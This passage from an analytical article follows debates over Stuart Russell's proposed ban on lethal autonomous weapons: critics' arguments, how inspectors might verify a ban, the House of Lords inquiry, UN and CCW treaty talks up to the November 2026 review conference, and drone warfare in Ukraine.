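Scott also attributed to Russell the view that "we must stop all research in the field", and called it arguably naïve because adversaries would carry on. Russell's statements contradict this attribution if "the field" means military AI. He told the Lords committee he had said in the Reith Lecture that the issue was "not about the general morality of defence research". He argued that people whose taxes pay soldiers to risk death for them can hardly call it moral to refuse to help protect those soldiers. He added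 that AI researchers in California were reluctant to write algorithms that could decide to kill people, but not reluctant to work on defence in general.

Scott concludes with a narrower version of this argument, that refusing to research autonomous weapons would prevent research on how to combat them. This version has more basis, because the code of conduct Russell suggested in 2013 would have stopped computer scientists from designing algorithms for such weapons at all. But a treaty need not go that far, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its members to study protection against the weapons it bans.

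Some members of the Data Ethics Club were disappointed that Russell treated legal responsibility as almost a solved problem, with courts treating an unlawful attack as a matter of either criminal intent or criminal negligence. They thought drones might attract users precisely because an attacker could plausibly deny having sent them.

In 2023, Lord Hamilton told Russell that nobody had been prosecuted for a drone attack on a wedding in Afghanistan because prosecutors would have had to prove a war crime, and asked whether the same barrier would apply to AI weapons. Russell presumed that the commander in that attack had made a mistake in good faith. He said a commander who launches a machine known to be unable to tell civilians from combatants has no such excuse, because the decision to use an indiscriminate weapon is deliberate. His answer does not cover a machine that passes its tests and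 then fails, or an attack that investigators cannot trace.

### Trager's case for nonproliferation first

Robert Trager, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, shared Russell's aims but doubted that a ban could come first. In a summer 2022 reply in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that major powers rarely give up an important military technology unless they have a substitute for it.

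On this view, the Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent. Its leading members could renounce germ weapons because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purpose. The Soviet Union broke the convention with a large secret programme, but this did little harm to the other members' security. Autonomous weapons will probably do things no other weapon can, so a state that gave them up would have more to lose if a rival cheated. Trager also thought states rely on inspections only when a missed violation would do them little harm.

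Trager therefore proposed to stop advanced autonomous weapons from spreading and then build rules against their use, as states had done with nuclear weapons. The two efforts would support each other. The major powers would have to offer security guarantees to countries that gave up a means of defence, and he acknowledged that the plan might fail.

Trager's explanation of why governments resist a ban is convincing, but his remedy, nonproliferation, would be harder to apply to small armed drones than to nuclear weapons, because the drones need no scarce materials that states can guard. It would also leave the major powers free to mass-produce the weapons, and some could leak to terrorists. The size-limited ban might answer his objection better than the total ban does. It would let the major powers keep the large autonomous weapons for which they have no substitute, and they already have many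 other ways to kill people in a city.

### How inspectors might check a ban

Russell told the Lords committee that trying to contain the software would probably be futile because code that could direct a weapon was already in the public domain. A ban would instead apply to the physical weapon, to prevent mass production, which a state or armed group would find hard to hide. He suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose controls are meant to stop civilian chemicals from ending up in weapons.

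The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, raised the obvious problem. An inspector can count drones in a factory, but only the code may show whether they are autonomous. Russell agreed, and added that a government could reprogram every drone as soon as the inspectors had left. He proposed two rules for remotely piloted weapons:

- **A physical gap.** Nothing should connect the onboard computer to the circuit that drops the grenade or launches the missile. New software alone could not then make the weapon autonomous.
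- **A count of piloting stations.** The number of weapons should bear a sensible relation to the number of stations from which people can fly them. A million drones and a hundred stations would be suspicious.

The gap would work best on drones that release a weapon. Many attack drones instead fly into their target and explode. Once a pilot has armed one of these, software that controls only the steering can still choose the victim. A rule for such drones would also have to restrict their automatic guidance, which armies value as a defence against jamming.

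Counting stations is also less reliable for single-use drones. A pilot who uses ten a day needs 300 a month, so a large stock for each station could be meant for human pilots. The method could still reveal a force of millions, which is the danger Russell most wanted to prevent, but it would not show whether a few thousand drones were autonomous.

### Britain's definition and the House of Lords inquiry

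Russell called Britain a good-faith participant in the Geneva talks, but its policy puzzled him. The government had said since 2013 that it did not intend to develop weapons that operated without human intervention, yet it opposed a treaty against them. He told the committee that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, this policy was "military suicide", because Britain was insisting that its enemies stay free to build the weapons it had renounced.

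He thought the British definition explained this, because it required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent". Britain classed simpler machines as merely automated, so it was giving up only "weapons that may never exist". *Shifting definitions* (2018), a briefing from the British disarmament group Article 36, had made a similar criticism five years earlier.

Russell's account was partly out of date. Tom Watts told the committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the Ministry of Defence had withdrawn the doctrine containing that definition. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, welcomed that the phrase had disappeared from the government's newer policy, which called it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But the ministry had not adopted another definition, so it was still unclear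 what the defence minister James Cartlidge was ruling out when, as Forces News reported, he told MPs in 2023 that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and did not intend to develop any.

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. In its summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee judged that the government had not kept its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". It recommended a definition of fully autonomous weapons close to Russell's, human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and an international ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It also adopted Russell's phrase "sole-ownership fallacy" and told ministers to prepare for enemies who had autonomous weapons too.

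The committee did not endorse Russell's ban. It wanted states to agree quickly on an "effective international instrument", but left open whether this should be a treaty or a set of non-binding measures. It would prohibit only systems that could not comply with international humanitarian law. A small drone that reliably recognised its targets might pass that test, but Russell's case rests on what an attacker could do with a million such drones.

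The UK government rejected both the definition and the call for a new instrument in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). Ministers argued that existing law prohibited the conduct that worried the committee. They feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They also argued that adversaries would use a treaty to hold back responsible states while continuing with their own weapons. Russell worried about the same adversaries but thought a treaty could restrain them, so the disagreement depends heavily on whether inspections would work.

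On the sole-ownership fallacy, ministers replied that the defence AI strategy already recognised the danger and that work on countermeasures was under way. They cited police counter-drone measures and existing export controls as protection against terrorists.

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said a swift international agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries", according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Computer Weekly reported that some peers criticised the government's reluctance to limit autonomous weapons, while others feared that too much caution would leave Britain behind its opponents.

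## Treaty talks and autonomous weapons since the lecture, 2021 to 2026

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 13 December 2021, five days after the BBC broadcast the lecture. The parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty, but they gave the Group of Governmental Experts ten days of meetings in 2022 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". This mandate did not commit them to new law. Russia objected to the agenda of the March 2022 session, held within two weeks of its invasion of Ukraine, so delegates had to talk informally.

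In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of drawing up the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty. The group was to finish in time for the 2026 review conference.

### The move to the General Assembly

Russell predicted in 2022 that the diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly took up the subject in 2023. Disarmament resolutions go to its First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then to the full Assembly for confirmation.

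| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 November: 164–5–8 | 22 December: 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 5 November: 161–3–13 | 2 December: 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 6 November: 156–5–8 | 1 December: 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 29 October: 163 in favour | |

The first resolution referred to an "urgent need" to address the weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The second set up talks in New York in 2025 that were open to all states, including those outside the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* says the count rose from 161 votes in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly because of five countries, including Botswana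 and Grenada.

The third resolution returned the matter to the CCW in Geneva, calling on it to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

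Russell's prediction was therefore only half right. The Assembly let supporters of new rules show how many they were. It could also have started negotiating a treaty but did not, and its resolutions are not binding.

A vote for one of these resolutions is also weak evidence of support for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the states that voted against or abstained in 2024. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The 15 abstainers included China, India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, along with five NATO members near the war in Ukraine: Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. The United States appears on neither list, although it opposed binding rules.

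### A definition and a draft mandate

The Group of Governmental Experts finished its work on 5 September 2026. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced that the 128 parties had agreed on a text after talks led by the Netherlands, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text defined lethal autonomous weapons, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition had been a sticking point since the expert meetings of 2014, so agreeing on one was real progress, but a shared definition does not commit states to giving up the weapons.

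Two proposals for the next stage followed in October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks. He made the proposal as incoming chair of one of the review conference's main committees, so it was an attempt at a compromise and not simply Peru's national position, though it still provided for treaty negotiations.

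### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November and was scheduled to last five days. The previous Friday, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called for binding rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted them drafted within a year, and that the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo backed that request.

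Russia used procedure to slow the conference down. The day before it opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers speak, a move that would particularly affect the European Union. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites Politico's reporting that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept the observers out, so delegates met informally to get around the veto.

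The United States proposed five more years of discussion, limited to optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. This account of Britain's conduct comes from other delegations, but it fits the government's rejection of a new instrument in 2024.

France and Germany took positions in between. France wanted a "hybrid document" with both binding and non-binding parts. Germany preferred an "international instrument", which might or might not be legally binding, to a binding protocol.

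Supporters of binding rules had a large majority. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). In 2020 Human Rights Watch had counted 30 states in favour of a ban. That count isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because a binding instrument might regulate some autonomous weapons without banning them, but support for new law had clearly grown.

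The talks required consensus, so the majority could not overrule any country that objected. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that by Friday evening the talks were running late and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

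The conference ended at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, after hours of argument over a few words, including "negotiate". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept that word in the final report, so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Group of Governmental Experts has two years to do this and will report in 2028. The decision places the instrument under international humanitarian law but does not mention a legally binding instrument.

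The 2021 mandate used the same verb, but applied it to "possible measures" rather than an instrument, and set no deadline. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states can regulate. That division leaves the same gap as the House of Lords committee's 2023 proposal, because an accurate weapon could be lawful even if somebody might use it to massacre civilians.

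The experts also need consensus to finish the text, and Løvold pointed out that a later CCW meeting would still have to adopt it as a protocol. Russia or any other party could block it at either stage.

### Reactions to the mandate

Thöni called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

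The Red Cross was more critical, and regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was a moral red line and "not something that you can fix with better technology". In *ICRC president* (2026), a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Mirjana Spoljaric argued that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

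Campaigners had hoped for more. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down", and another campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that the technology was advancing faster than the talks. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider negotiating outside the CCW, as they did for the landmine treaty, an approach Russell had mentioned in 2022. About 100 states might support such a treaty, but few of them are leading makers of autonomous weapons.

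### Who chooses the target in Ukraine

Most autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine is terminal guidance. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the video link. Such a drone becomes a lethal autonomous weapon only if the pilot sends it to an area and its software selects what to attack there.

Terminal guidance has a large military benefit. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At $500 per drone, a typical price for a small Ukrainian attack drone, each hit costs between $2,500 and $5,000 without the software and around $700 or less with it, before the price of the guidance unit. An army therefore has a strong reason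 to buy the software even if it does not want machines to choose whom to kill.

But such drones were still rare in 2024. Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of nearly two million drones in total, or about one in 200.

Reports from November 2026 differ on whether machines have begun to select targets themselves. NPR described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people in control "for now", though very remotely. According to Stanciuc, campaigners say armies have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza.

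Both could be true, since a few trials would not change the general picture. Some of the disagreement also comes from differing definitions. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase also covers software that recommends targets to an officer, which falls outside Russell's definition.

### Numbers, swarms and defences

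States now make small attack drones in the quantities that Russell's argument requires. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said his country produced 2.2 million drones in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. A million drones at $500 each would cost $500 million, five times the total at the $100 price suggested on the Future of Life Institute's side of the debate, and far more than at Russell's guess of £6 per weapon. The drones are also much larger than a tin of shoe polish, so a shipping container would hold far fewer of them.

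Nobody is known to have used an antipersonnel swarm of the kind Russell described, in which thousands of weapons hunt people without individual pilots. The swarms in use are much smaller. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with one scouting drone and two that dropped bombs. Soldiers set the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. The software cut the crew from nine people to three, which is still one person per drone.

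The attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 was closer to the shipping container scenario in Russell's essay. Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in wooden cabins on lorries, drove them close to the bases and released them by remote control. The operation showed that an attacker can smuggle armed drones deep into a hostile country and surprise a well-armed defender. However, the targets were parked bombers, not people, and Zelensky said that there were as many operators as drones.

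Defences have improved, and they have also pushed designers towards autonomy. Jamming stops many piloted drones, so both armies have turned to terminal guidance and to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, whose signals can't be jammed. The cable keeps a person in control, so it is an alternative to autonomy, but it limits the drone's range and manoeuvrability. Soldiers have hung nets over roads near the front, similar to the chicken wire Scharre suggested. Ukraine also uses interceptor drones costing a few thousand dollars against long-range attack drones that cost Russia many times more.

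These measures protect troops and cities that have had years to prepare. In Sudan, by contrast, drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in 2026, according to UN figures cited by NPR. As far as is known, people chose the targets there, so the figure shows how much harm fairly ordinary drones can do to people with no defence against them, rather than the danger of autonomy.

Meanwhile, armies are organising to use more autonomous systems. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the American delegation in Geneva asked for five more years of talks.

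### Russell's allies and the AI profession

Russell's allies at the Future of Life Institute made a case close to his, though the Reuters, AFP and NPR reports on the November conference do not quote Russell himself. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the institute, told NPR that autonomous weapons were likely to proliferate because individuals and criminal groups could buy or even build them, unlike nuclear weapons. Max Tegmark, who had hosted the 2019 meeting on a size limit, blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

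None of the three reports mentions the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers or the Association for Computing Machinery, the societies Russell had urged to take a position. The pressure on governments came from the Red Cross, the UN, the Pope and campaign groups.

Google, a large employer of AI researchers, has moved away from the rule Russell proposed in 2013. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to design AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025.
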